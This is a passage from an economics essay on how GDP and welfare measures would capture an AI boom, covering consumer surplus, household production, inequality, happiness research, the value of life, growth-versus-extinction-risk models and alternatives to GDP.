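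The value w comes from choice experiments. Sex, Drugs and Economics (2025) describes one that offered each participant a single choice between keeping Facebook and giving it up for a month for a payment. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of 12 payments between $1 and $1,000, with at least 200 people at each. They carried out the choice of one in every 200 participants, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly. The share of people who refuse each payment gives a demand curve. If half refuse $40, for instance, the median user values a month of Facebook at $40.

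On this evidence, counting Facebook would have added a total of 0.68 percentage points to American growth between 2003 and 2017, or about 0.05 points a year. Average annual growth would have risen only from 1.83 to 1.87 percent.

Avinash Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated in 2025 that generative AI gave Americans a consumer surplus of $97 billion in 2024. The average user in their experiment wanted $98 to give it up for a month, and the researchers multiplied this by about 82 million adult users and 12 months. The total is roughly 0.3 percent of GDP. Hardly anyone used such tools before late 2022, so including this surplus in GDP would have added between 0.1 and 0.2 percentage points a year to growth.

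That figure is old for such a fast-moving technology, and today's surplus could be much larger. The method also has several weaknesses. People generally demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. A few very high valuations can raise the average far above what a typical user would accept. Some users need AI for their jobs, and GDP already includes part of what they produce with it. Giving up a tool for a month may also be easier than giving it up for good, which would make the estimate too low.

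GDP-B also treats free and paid services inconsistently. It counts a free service at its full value to users but, like GDP, counts a paid one only at its price. A chatbot worth $98 a month to a user would add $98 if it were free and $20 if it cost $20, unless statisticians also estimated the surplus on everything people pay for.

### Work done at home

GDP has always excluded unpaid housework, as BEA's *Household Production Economic Statistics* explains, and AI is changing how people do some of it. In their scenarios to 2030, Korinek and colleagues put no value on AI's use in household production, which they note is largely outside GDP. They cite *What is generative AI worth?* (2026), a working paper by David Nguyen, Brynjolfsson and co-authors.

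The gains per person may be substantial. Stanford (2026) reports that generative AI makes people 76 to 176 percent more efficient at digital chores such as job hunting and planning travel. Chores that used to take an hour a week would then take 22 to 34 minutes. At $25 an hour, the time saved is worth about $560 to $830 a year, none of which appears in GDP.

In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) used browsing records from American homes between 2021 and 2024 to study what people do with the time AI saves them. To separate the effect of ChatGPT from differences between adopters and non-adopters, they compared households whose earlier browsing had made them more or less likely to find it useful. Those who adopted it spent substantially more time on leisure browsing and no less on productive tasks, which suggests that people took at least part of the gain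 as leisure. Office workers may also use the time AI saves to take it easier, in which case output per recorded hour would stay flat even though their working day had improved.

AI can also move work out of the market. Suppose a family stops paying an accountant $300 and does its taxes with a free chatbot. If the accountant finds equally productive work elsewhere, real GDP is unchanged, although the family has both its tax return and whatever else the $300 now buys. GDP overstates the gain when work moves into the market. If parents take jobs and pay for childcare they used to provide themselves, GDP rises by the full price of the childcare, even though the children were already being looked after.

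BEA has tracked household production in a separate account for nearly 30 years, and its *Research Spotlight* describes a 2026 working paper by Benjamin Bridgman that adds much more detail. But the account values unpaid work mainly by multiplying the hours spent on it by a domestic worker's wage. If AI halved the time a chore took, the account would show less household production, even though the chore still got done.

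## Output and welfare: distribution, leisure, length of life and risk

Even a perfectly accurate GDP figure would measure only what an economy produces. Higher output makes people better off if it raises consumption, if most people share in the increase, and if they value the extra consumption. These assumptions are usually fairly safe, but none of them could be taken for granted in a fast AI boom.

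GDP includes investment, which nobody consumes. In Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, people save 56 percent of output. If Americans raised their saving rate to that level at once from 20 percent, their consumption would drop by 45 percent. Even if the investment paid off and output grew by 18 percent a year, consumption would take between three and four years to recover, while GDP boomed the whole time.

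The extra consumption may also not reach most people. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario for 2030, GDP is 32 percent higher than without AI, but labour's share of income is 45 percent instead of 60. Workers as a group therefore earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, and the owners of capital get the whole gain.

How much people value extra consumption depends on how much they already have. It also depends on changes in their working hours, health and chances of survival, which GDP does not include.

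### Consumption-equivalent welfare

Jones and Klenow (2010), in *Beyond GDP?*, combine consumption, leisure, inequality and length of life in one number. Imagine someone who will live a whole life in France without knowing in advance who they will be. They might be rich or poor, overworked or idle, and they might die young. Now offer them the same lottery in the United States, with everyone's consumption multiplied by λ. Consumption-equivalent welfare is the λ that makes the two lotteries equally attractive. In its simplest form,

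log λ = u × (e − e\*)/e\* + log(c/c\*) + v(ℓ) − v(ℓ\*) − ½(s² − s\*²),

where the stars mark American values. Here e is life expectancy, c is average consumption, v(ℓ) is the value of leisure and s is the spread of consumption between people (the standard deviation of its logarithm). A wider spread lowers welfare because an extra dollar is worth less to someone who already consumes a lot. The remaining term, u, is the wellbeing from one year of life. Jones and Klenow chose it so that the remaining life of a 40-year-old American is worth $6 million. On that value, living 1 percent longer is worth a little over 4 percent more consumption.

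French income per person was 67 percent of the American level in 2005, but French welfare was 92 percent of the American level in the full calculation, which uses household surveys. The table shows the effects that account for the difference, in logarithms times 100, which are close to percentages.

| | France | United States | Effect on French welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 80.1 years | 77.4 years | +15.5 |
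| Consumption as a share of income | 79% | 90% | −15.2 |
| Hours worked per person per year | 535 | 877 | +8.3 |
| Spread of consumption | 0.42 | 0.54 | +10.2 |
| Spread of yearly hours worked | 747 | 1,091 | +12.4 |

Most poorer countries are further behind the United States in welfare than in income. South Africa in 1993 had 16 percent of American income but only 7 percent of American welfare, mainly because its people died younger and consumption was very unequal.

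The same formula can measure how a country's welfare changes over time. In seven countries between the 1980s and the mid-2000s, welfare grew an average of 3.1 percent a year, compared with 2.1 percent for income. Longer lives account for almost all of the difference. In the United States, rising consumption inequality reduced welfare growth by about a quarter of a percentage point a year.

### If output doubles and the labour share falls

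Suppose AI doubles output while the labour share falls from 60 to 45 percent. Total wages rise by half, and income from capital rises by 175 percent. If everyone earns the same wage and consumes the same fraction of income, and working hours and lifespans don't change, the effect on welfare depends on who owns the capital.

| Owners of capital | Gain of the richest tenth | Gain of everyone else | Gain in welfare |
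|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Richest tenth own 80% | 155% | 66% | 73% |
| Richest tenth own all of it | 159% | 50% | 58% |
| Richest tenth go from 80% to all of it | 213% | 31% | 43% |
| Richest tenth own all of it, but a new 27% tax on capital income goes to everyone equally | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The 80 percent figure is plausible. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected the wealthiest tenth of American households to hold that share of wealth by 2050 under the survey's rapid scenario.

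If output rose by only a third, people who live on wages alone would just break even, roughly as workers do in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario. Assuming equal wages also hides the losses of some workers, such as those in cognitive jobs, whose pay falls in that scenario.

By this measure, only extreme inequality would cancel out a doubling of consumption. The spread of consumption in the United States would have to rise from 0.54 to about 1.3; South Africa's was 0.86. But the measure leaves out political freedom and public safety, both of which could suffer if a small group owned nearly everything.

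The tax in the last row shows how much depends on policy. In the survey, 72 percent of the economists favoured retraining, which helps people earn wages but does not spread income from capital. A universal basic income would spread that income, but only 37 percent supported it.

### Fewer hours or no job

Jones and Klenow count every waking hour outside paid work as leisure or work at home. On their figures for the United States, if everyone worked a quarter less, the extra free time would be worth about 20 percent of consumption, before subtracting lost pay. If a quarter of workers lost their jobs instead and the rest kept their hours, the formula would still give a gain of about 11 percent. That gain is hard to believe for people who wanted to keep working. The formula counts their lost earnings as lower consumption but leaves out the loss of status, company and purpose.

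In China, happiness fell and then recovered during decades of extraordinary growth, according to *The Easterlin Paradox* (O'Connor, 2026), a review of research on income and happiness. Earlier studies that O'Connor cites attribute the fall to rising unemployment and cuts to the welfare state, but so much else changed in China that nobody can isolate the effect of unemployment. The episode is still a useful warning, since an AI boom could also combine rapid growth with widespread job loss.

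In the rapid scenario, the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expected AI to remove about 10 million American jobs by 2050. That fall in employment could mean that 10 million people have retired early on income from shares or that they are looking for work that no longer exists. To distinguish these cases, statisticians would need to know whether people chose to stop working and whether they still have an income.

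Some jobs would be easier to give up than others. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* cites studies in which more automatable jobs tended to be less satisfying, though their data come from 2013. Anton Korinek and Megan Juelfs argue that a planner who cared about everyone's wellbeing would phase out work gradually, starting with people who produce little and get little from their jobs besides pay.

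### Whether growth makes people happier

A more direct way to test whether people value extra output is to ask them how satisfied they are. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin noticed that richer people and richer countries report more happiness at any given time, but that happiness doesn't seem to rise as a country grows. Easterlin and O'Connor (2025) defend the modern version of this paradox in *The Easterlin Paradox*, which holds that long-run changes in happiness are not significantly related to long-run growth in income. The claim concerns people's judgement of their lives as a whole, not their mood over the past day.

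The best-known challenge came from Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers, who argued in 2008 that countries do become happier as they grow, by about as much as the differences between rich and poor countries would suggest. More recent data can support them. *easterlin paradox* (2026), an analysis of 156 countries between 2010 and 2024, finds that doubling income per person is associated with about half a point more life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10, and with about 0.9 points more within countries over time.

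O'Connor objects that such tests pick up the fall in happiness during recessions and its rise in recoveries, which are little evidence of the long-run trend. He recommends comparing trends over at least ten years. Using data on up to 123 countries, he and Easterlin found that, even on their largest estimate, an extra percentage point of growth would take about 100 years to raise happiness by one point.

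An extra percentage point of growth for 100 years makes a country 2.7 times as rich as it would otherwise have been. A one-point rise in happiness from that gain is slightly more than the difference between rich and poor countries implies. If the same relation held at growth of 30 percent a year, happiness would rise by a point in about four years. The main weakness of the case for growth is that the long-run estimates are too uncertain to rule out no effect.

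People may also change what they mean by the same answer to a life-satisfaction question. Someone who rates their life 7 out of 10 today may have a better life in mind than someone who gave the same answer in 1955. *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (Prati and Senik, 2026) corrects for this by using people's ratings of their past lives as well as their present ones. After the correction, American wellbeing rose about as much as GDP between the 1950s and the early 2000s. But the correction relies on memory, and if people remember the past as worse than it was, it would create a false rise in wellbeing.

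Easterlin's own explanation is that people judge their incomes against other people's and against what they are used to. If so, the distribution of gains from an AI boom matters even more than the table above suggests, because people whose total income rose 31 percent while the richest tenth's tripled might feel worse off. O'Connor cites studies in which growth was more likely to bring happiness when inequality was stable or falling.

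Poor countries probably have more happiness to gain from growth. According to the Economics Observatory, national income is linked to happiness in poor countries even after allowing for health and social support, whereas in rich countries those two factors may explain most of the link. But O'Connor finds no stronger long-run relation in less developed countries. The evidence is too mixed to support either the view that growth reliably makes rich countries happier or the post-growth view that it no longer does.

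### Why extra years become more valuable

A person can always add another year to life, but another car adds less than the one before. Hall and Jones (2007), in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, build on this difference. In their basic model, wellbeing over a lifetime is the number of years lived times the wellbeing from each year, which is

u(c) = b + c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ),

where c is consumption, b is a constant and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, as in the Euler equation for interest rates. When γ is above 1, u can never exceed b, however rich a person becomes.

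An average American values a year of life at about six times yearly consumption, or roughly $240,000. If γ = 2 and today's American consumption is set at 1, then b is 7 and wellbeing per year is 6. Wellbeing would be 6.5 if consumption doubled, 6.75 if it doubled again and 7 if it were infinite. The first doubling therefore raises lifetime wellbeing by 8 percent, the same as living 8 percent longer. After that doubling, a year of life would be worth 13 times yearly consumption, or about $1 million.

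Hall and Jones use this to explain why the share of resources Americans spent on health rose from 5 percent in 1950 to 15 percent in 2000. They projected that the optimal share would probably pass 30 percent by the middle of this century. The rise is usually attributed to new and expensive treatments, and people also seem to want more health care as they get richer, since health spending has risen in every OECD country with data, under very different insurance systems. The projection depends on medicine continuing to find ways to lengthen life. The share would stop rising if no treatment could keep anyone alive past 100.

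### Faster growth against a chance of extinction

If life becomes more valuable as people get richer, risks to life become more costly. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, studies an AI that makes consumption grow at rate g but has a chance m of killing everyone in each year of use. Using it for another year is worthwhile as long as

g > m × V,

where V is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. With V at 6, growth of 10 percent a year and a 1 percent risk, the year is worth 10 − 6 = 4 percent of consumption. At a 2 percent risk it is worth −2 percent, and society should not use the AI at all. GDP would grow 10 percent in both cases.

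As people get richer, V rises until the risk is no longer worth taking, and how soon that happens depends on γ. If the yearly risk of extinction is 1 percent, the AI should run until V reaches 10. If γ is 1, V takes 40 years to get there. By then consumption has grown 55-fold, and the total chance of extinction is one in three. If γ is 2, the AI should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is 57 percent higher and the total risk is 4 percent. Jones made up the yearly risks for illustration, so the difference between the two cases matters more than the exact dates.

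His second model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk at the start. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting when the alternative is ordinary growth of 2 percent a year. In the last two columns, AI also halves the death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
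|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

At γ = 2, infinite consumption would raise everyone's wellbeing from today's 6 a year to 7. Ordinary growth would raise it to an average of 6.5, with later years discounted. The gamble therefore breaks even when the chance of survival is 6.5/7, or 92.9 percent, which leaves a risk of 7.1 percent.

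Longer lives change the answer so much because a year of life gained directly offsets a year put at risk. In the model, halving the death rate makes the discounted future a third larger, which by itself justifies a risk of up to 25 percent whatever γ is. With infinite consumption and γ at 2, giving the future more weight through a much lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7 to 3 percent if death rates stay the same, but raises it from 30 to 91 percent if they halve. The 91 percent figure depends partly on population growing faster for ever. Jones also finds that, with no discounting and a fixed number of births, doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50 percent.

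Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, goes furthest in weighing longer lives against the risk of catastrophe. If AI raised people's average remaining life from 40 to 1,400 years, launching it at once would increase their expected years of life unless the chance of catastrophe exceeded 97 percent. If remaining life rose only to 60 years, the limit would be 33 percent. Both figures cover only people alive today, not the future generations that extinction would prevent. They also assume that the only alternative to launching now is never launching. Bostrom finds that when safety research is reducing the risk, it is often better to delay the launch, though usually for a few years at most.

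Jones treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. Many people disagree. One reason, given by Growiec and Prettner (2025) in *The Economics of p(doom)*, is that humanity can recover from individual deaths because survivors can have children, but it cannot recover from extinction. The acceptable risk of extinction is far lower in their model than in his. With growth of 30 percent a year, a discount rate of 3 percent and γ at 1.5, it is 0.28 percent.

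Most of that caution comes from the high value they place on life today. Their results imply that present consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life stops being worth living. At γ = 1.5, this makes a year of life worth more than 400 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. People's choices about risk imply a value much closer to Jones's, so his cutoffs are the better guide for anyone who accepts the rest of the framework.

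Even Jones's less cautious framework supports heavy spending on safety. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) reasons that someone who values their life at $10 million should pay $100,000, more than a year of GDP per person, to avoid a 1 percent chance of death. Spread over 20 years, this would justify spending about 5 percent of GDP a year if the spending eliminated the risk. In most versions of his model, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified even without counting future generations.

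### The case for keeping GDP

GDP measures production well, but it was never meant to measure welfare. Simon Kuznets, who produced the first official estimates of American national income, warned Congress in 1934 that they were a poor guide to the nation's welfare. GDP also shows how much there is to share, which a government would need to know before designing something like the 27 percent tax.

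GDP figures come out within weeks of the end of a quarter, and most countries follow the same rules in compiling them. To measure welfare, Jones and Klenow needed detailed household surveys, and the most recent one in the 2015 revision of their paper dates from 2008. They also had to decide what a life is worth, which calculating GDP does not require. Raising their figure from $5 million to $7 million widens the typical gap between a country's welfare and its income from 30 percent to 40 percent.

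GDP per person also tracks broader measures of welfare closely. Across Jones and Klenow's 13 countries, its correlation with welfare is 0.98, and the correlation between their growth rates is 0.97. The first correlation would still be high if GDP misstated welfare by 25 to 50 percent, because the richest country in the sample has more than 64 times the income of the poorest. Both correlations also come from decades in which people lived longer as they grew richer and most adults could earn a wage, and an AI boom might change either of those conditions.

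Switching to consumption-equivalent welfare would not solve this. Jones and Klenow (2016) acknowledge in *Appendix for “Beyond GDP?”* that their index handles transitions badly, because it assumes that people will live their whole lives under the conditions of a single year. That assumption would fail in a boom that changed wages and death rates within a few years, which is when the index would be most needed. A more practical answer is to publish GDP alongside median consumption, involuntary unemployment and life expectancy, and let readers decide how to weigh them.

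## Measuring welfare when priorities change

Anyone who weighs several indicators has to apply a set of priorities, and a decade of rapid growth could change people's priorities. A measure of progress compares two dates using a single set. If people's priorities change between those dates, whether life appears to have improved can depend on whether the measure uses the old priorities or the new ones.

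Three kinds of change can look alike in the data. People may buy a different mix of things as they get richer, even though their tastes are the same, as when a family eats out more after a pay rise. Tastes may change, so that the same family buys different things at the same income and prices. Or a society may change its aims, for instance by putting safety ahead of growth. New aims may affect laws and public budgets before they affect what people buy. They can also arise without any change in individual tastes, if a different group gains power.

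### When old and new preferences disagree

Suppose an economy produces only machine-made goods and hours of human care. Over ten years, output of goods rises from 100 to 200, while hours of care fall from 100 to 70. At the start, people spend 80 percent of their money on goods and 20 percent on care, whatever the prices. By the end, they do the reverse.

Over the same ten years, living standards rise by 62 percent if measured with the old preferences (2^0.8 × 0.7^0.2 ≈ 1.62) and fall by 14 percent if measured with the new ones (2^0.2 × 0.7^0.8 ≈ 0.86).

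If spending shifted evenly over the decade, a chained index would show a gain of 18 percent, which differs from the result under either set of preferences. It would instead show the 14 percent loss if tastes changed before output did, and the 62 percent gain if tastes changed afterwards.

A chained index can rise even when the economy ends up where it started. Suppose output changes first, then tastes, then output returns to its original level, and finally tastes return to what they were. In this example, the chained index ends up 88 percent higher.

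### Why chained consumption can mislead

Baqaee and Burstein (2021) explain in *Welfare and Output with Income Effects and Taste Shocks* that chained real consumption reliably measures welfare only if tastes stay the same and people divide their spending in the same proportions however rich they are. Neither condition holds in practice.

To measure welfare, Baqaee and Burstein ask how much income people with today's preferences would have needed in the past, at past prices, to be as well off as they are now. The difference between this measure and the chained index is

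welfare growth − measured growth = sum of (actual share − share under today's preferences) × rise in price,

added up over all goods and years. The "share under today's preferences" is what people with today's tastes and living standards would have spent on a good at the prices of the time.

If spending shifts only because prices changed, the two shares are equal and the chained index is right. This includes the earlier examples, where a low elasticity of substitution shifted spending away from cheap goods. The index is wrong when spending shifts because people are richer or want different things, and prices change at the same time.

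An AI boom could combine both changes on a large scale. Suppose machine-made goods become 90 percent cheaper relative to human services, and money incomes keep pace with the price of those services. Suppose also that the share of spending on services rises evenly from 50 to 80 percent over the same period, entirely because people are richer or their tastes have changed.

| Preferences used | Weight on machine-made goods | Rise in living standards |
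|---|---|---|
| Those at the start | 50% | 3.2 times |
| Chained index | falls from 50% to 20% | 2.2 times |
| Those at the end | 20% | 1.6 times |

The chained index reflects only about half of the shift in spending, because it weights the early price cuts by these goods' share of spending at the time. People with the later preferences care less about these goods, so they would value the entire fall in price less.

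Baqaee and Burstein found that US total factor productivity grew 60 percent between 1947 and 2014 on the usual chained measure. If changes in income and tastes caused all the movement of spending between industries, it grew only about 46 percent measured by 2014 preferences, but 78 percent by 1947 preferences. US consumption per person grew 4.3-fold between 1947 and 2019 on the chained measure, but as little as 3.5-fold by 2019 preferences, which would lower annual growth from 2.0 to 1.8 percent. That error is modest, but relative prices changed far less over this period than they might in an AI boom.

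The true figures probably lie nearer to the lower ones. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas cites an estimate by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri that rising incomes explain over 75 percent of the movement between sectors as economies develop, and changes in relative prices only about a quarter.

Baqaee and Burstein favour using today's preferences to judge the past, since those are the preferences of the people making the comparison. A government deciding now whether to speed up AI can use only present preferences. Both present and future preferences can bias the comparison, because people today may undervalue things they have never tried, and future preferences may partly be a product of the technology being judged. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that AI systems could become very good at satisfying wants that they helped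 to create. High satisfaction under the new preferences would then be poor evidence that the change had been good for people.

### Health, values and the fifteen-hour week

The growing share of American spending that goes to health is the clearest case of priorities changing with income. In Hall and Jones's model, this share can grow without any change in tastes.

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart looked for changes in people's values. Starting in 1970, people surveyed in six Western European countries chose the two most important of four national goals: keeping order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government and protecting free speech. At first, those who chose the first two goals outnumbered those who chose the last two by about four to one. By 2000 the two groups were roughly equal.

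Inglehart argued that people who grow up in safety and comfort take them for granted, and largely keep the values they formed when young. On this account, values change mainly as one generation replaces another, which would be too slow to keep up with an economy that doubled every five years. Harold Clarke and Nitish Dutt pointed out in 1991 that none of the survey's four goals concerns jobs, a gap that matters for AI. When unemployment rather than inflation is the main worry, people stop choosing "rising prices" and may look less concerned with material security than they are.

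John Maynard Keynes tried to forecast priorities in his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*. He expected living standards in the leading economies to rise four- to eightfold within a century, and thought a 15-hour working week would then be enough. American output per person has since risen at least sixfold, yet a full-time job still takes about 40 hours a week.

Keynes's forecast of a 15-hour week was closer to the truth for whole populations than for workers. On Jones and Klenow's figures, paid work averaged about 17 hours a week per person in the United States and 10 in France, counting children and pensioners. People took much of their extra free time as longer schooling and retirement. Those with jobs kept working partly because higher pay makes an hour off more expensive, and partly because new products gave them more to buy. Keynes had also recognised that the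 desire to be better off than other people might never be satisfied. He got the growth of income about right but misjudged what people would do with it, and forecasts of preferences after an AI boom could go wrong in the same way.

### What may gain value

If machines make most things cheaply, spending should move towards whatever they cannot supply. In his slides, Korinek describes the price of machine-made goods falling continually until "human touch" becomes the bottleneck. Trammell and Korinek repeat his list of services for which people may stay in demand: childcare and other work that depends on human connection, sport and the arts, religious services, and oversight of the values that AI systems follow. They add that economic theory cannot predict what these services will cost. *What Will Remain for People to Do* also gives a moral reason for keeping some work human, which is that people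 may insist that a person make certain judgements even if a machine would make them better.

Imas expects a growing "relational sector", where customers are paying partly for a person's involvement. The richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, but the ratio is much larger for eating out, entertainment and education. This is evidence of what people buy when they have more money, but weaker evidence of what they would buy in a boom that made everyone richer, because some of those purchases may be attractive only while other people can't afford them.

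Experiments on human-made goods give mixed results:

- In work by Imas and Graelin Mandel, making an art print the only copy raised what people would pay by 44 percent if a human had made it and by 21 percent if AI had.
- Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026), in *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI*, found that listeners enjoyed AI-generated music, and sometimes preferred it, until they learned where it came from.
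- Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people a short story labelled as the work of either a human or an AI. Readers rated the "AI" story lower, but they were willing to pay just as much to finish it.

People clearly care who made something, at least when asked for an opinion. Whether they will pay for it is less certain, and none of these experiments can show how the preference would change if people became ten times richer.

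Trammell doubts that human services will dominate spending, because forecasters overlook goods that do not exist yet. In an interview with Patel, he said that a Mongolian economist around 1400 might have expected people to end up spending all their money on singers, but singers' share of spending has stayed negligible. Imas accepted that new machine-made goods could keep the share of human services small again, and said economists lack the data on consumer demand to settle the question. The answer depends on whether new machine-made products will appear faster than people tire of the old ones.

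Status goods raise a different problem, because their supply cannot grow. In earlier experiments by Imas and Kristóf Madarász, people were willing to pay about twice as much for the same product after learning that others, chosen at random, could not get it. If the people shut out lose about as much as the owners gain, society is no better off, but statisticians who treated exclusivity as higher quality would still record growth.

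Ruan argues that attention, care, legitimacy and trusted institutions will also remain scarce. The argument is conceptual and uses no data, though parts of it follow from arithmetic. A person has at most 24 hours of attention a day, however much there is to watch, and one group can gain a larger share of political influence only if another loses some. Inglehart's surveys provide some evidence that people rank political voice more highly when they feel secure. Since voice and physical safety have no market price, a consumption index gives them no weight, whether it uses old or new preferences.

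### The alternatives to GDP

In 2009, a commission led by Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi called for statistics to emphasize well-being more and production less. The most recent official attempt, *Counting What Counts* (2026) by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, proposes a dashboard of 31 indicators, including household income, healthy life expectancy, loneliness, trust, greenhouse gas emissions and the wealth share of the richest 1 percent. Many countries already collect nearly half of these indicators because they come from the UN's existing development goals.

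A dashboard lets people apply their own priorities, including new ones, but the choice of indicators still reflects what mattered to its designers. It also doesn't show whether welfare has improved overall when some indicators improve and others get worse. For this reason, the group recommended developing a few headline figures, but its members could not agree on any.

One option is to start with household disposable income per person and adjust it for inequality. A broader version would also lower the score of countries that do badly on health or the environment. Any such index needs weights. The Human Development Index gives its dimensions equal weight, which is simple but arbitrary. Experts could choose the weights, or statisticians could estimate them from what people say and do. If the weights stay fixed, they will become outdated as priorities change. If statisticians update and chain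 them, the index can end up at a different level even when all its components return to their starting values, as in the two-good example.

Asking people how satisfied they are with their lives avoids this difficulty, because each person applies their current priorities when answering. But the standards people use to judge their lives shift, a problem Prati and Senik tried to correct for. Sen pointed out another drawback, which is that people in bad circumstances often lower their expectations, so a contented answer does not prove that they have a good life.

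Amartya Sen's alternative is to measure capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be. Someone who fasts and someone who starves eat equally little, but only the one fasting could have eaten. If people keep every option they had before and gain new ones, they are at least as well off by both their old and their new preferences, provided the extra choice is not itself a burden. A chained index, by contrast, can give a lower value to a strictly larger set of affordable choices, as Baqaee and Burstein note. But most real changes add some options and remove others, and comparing capabilities then requires weighting the options too.

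### Growth of 15 percent with mass unemployment

An economy that grows 15 percent a year doubles its GDP in five years, even if a quarter of its workers lose their jobs in that time. An index that multiplies income per person by 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, would not change if income doubled but the Gini rose from 0.40 to 0.70. If taxes and transfers kept the Gini at 0.40, the index would double despite the job losses, because it does not measure employment.

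The UN dashboard would do better, since it covers unused labour, loneliness and life satisfaction as well as income. Unused labour usually includes people who want work or more hours but not those who have happily retired early, so this indicator would adjust if people stopped wanting jobs. The indicator for young people outside work, education and training would not, because it also counts those who are content. A more serious weakness is that several of the indicators are published two to four years late, by which time this economy would have grown by another 32 to 75 percent.

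Life satisfaction scores would probably fall when people lost their jobs, and would recover if they found a good life without one. But scores could also rise because people had resigned themselves to their situation, and the scores alone would not show which had happened. A capability measure could distinguish the two, because it records whether people still have a real choice to work and enough income to refuse.

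The right policy also depends on what people want from a job. *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023) contrasts a universal basic income, which replaces only lost pay, with a job guarantee, which also protects work as a source of meaning. Evidence from today's unemployed may not apply, because they live in a society where most adults work and expect others to. Korinek and Juelfs (2023), in *Preparing for the Non-Existent Future of Work*, call jobs "nostalgic" if they survive because customers prefer a human. A job guarantee might create many of these jobs, but it is unclear whether they would give people a sense of purpose.

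### Slower growth for safety

Suppose a country limits AI to reduce the risk of catastrophe, and its growth falls from 5 to 2 percent a year for a decade. Its output ends up 25 percent lower than it would have been. Income-based indices would show the lost output but not the lower risk. Life expectancy wouldn't show the lower risk either, because statisticians calculate it from past deaths.

None of the UN group's 31 indicators measures the chance of a catastrophe, although the group says that judging AI by its contribution to GDP alone would be "myopic". Its framework includes resilience, which the group admits is hard to measure. On the dashboard, a country that had given up some growth for safety would look much like one that had just grown more slowly.

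Life satisfaction might rise if people felt safer or fall if public debate frightened them, but neither change would show whether the danger had diminished. Ruan's version of the capability approach sets critical thresholds, below which no gain elsewhere can make up for a loss. This suits a society that puts survival first, but almost any new technology carries some risk, so the society would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

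*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* proposes a larger change of aims, in which rich countries would seek enough for everyone within environmental limits instead of the highest possible output. A society that adopted this aim might not see the missing 25 percent as a loss, but a measure based on its earlier aims would record a failure.

An index of expected welfare can weigh growth against the risk of extinction if someone estimates that risk. In Jones's model, if a year of life is worth six years of consumption, giving up 3 percentage points of growth is worthwhile when it lowers the yearly risk of extinction by more than half a percentage point. A government could publish its estimate of the risk beside the growth figures, though experts would disagree about the risk far more than about GDP. People value their lives more highly as they grow richer, so a trade that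 is worthwhile today would probably have even more support in a richer population.
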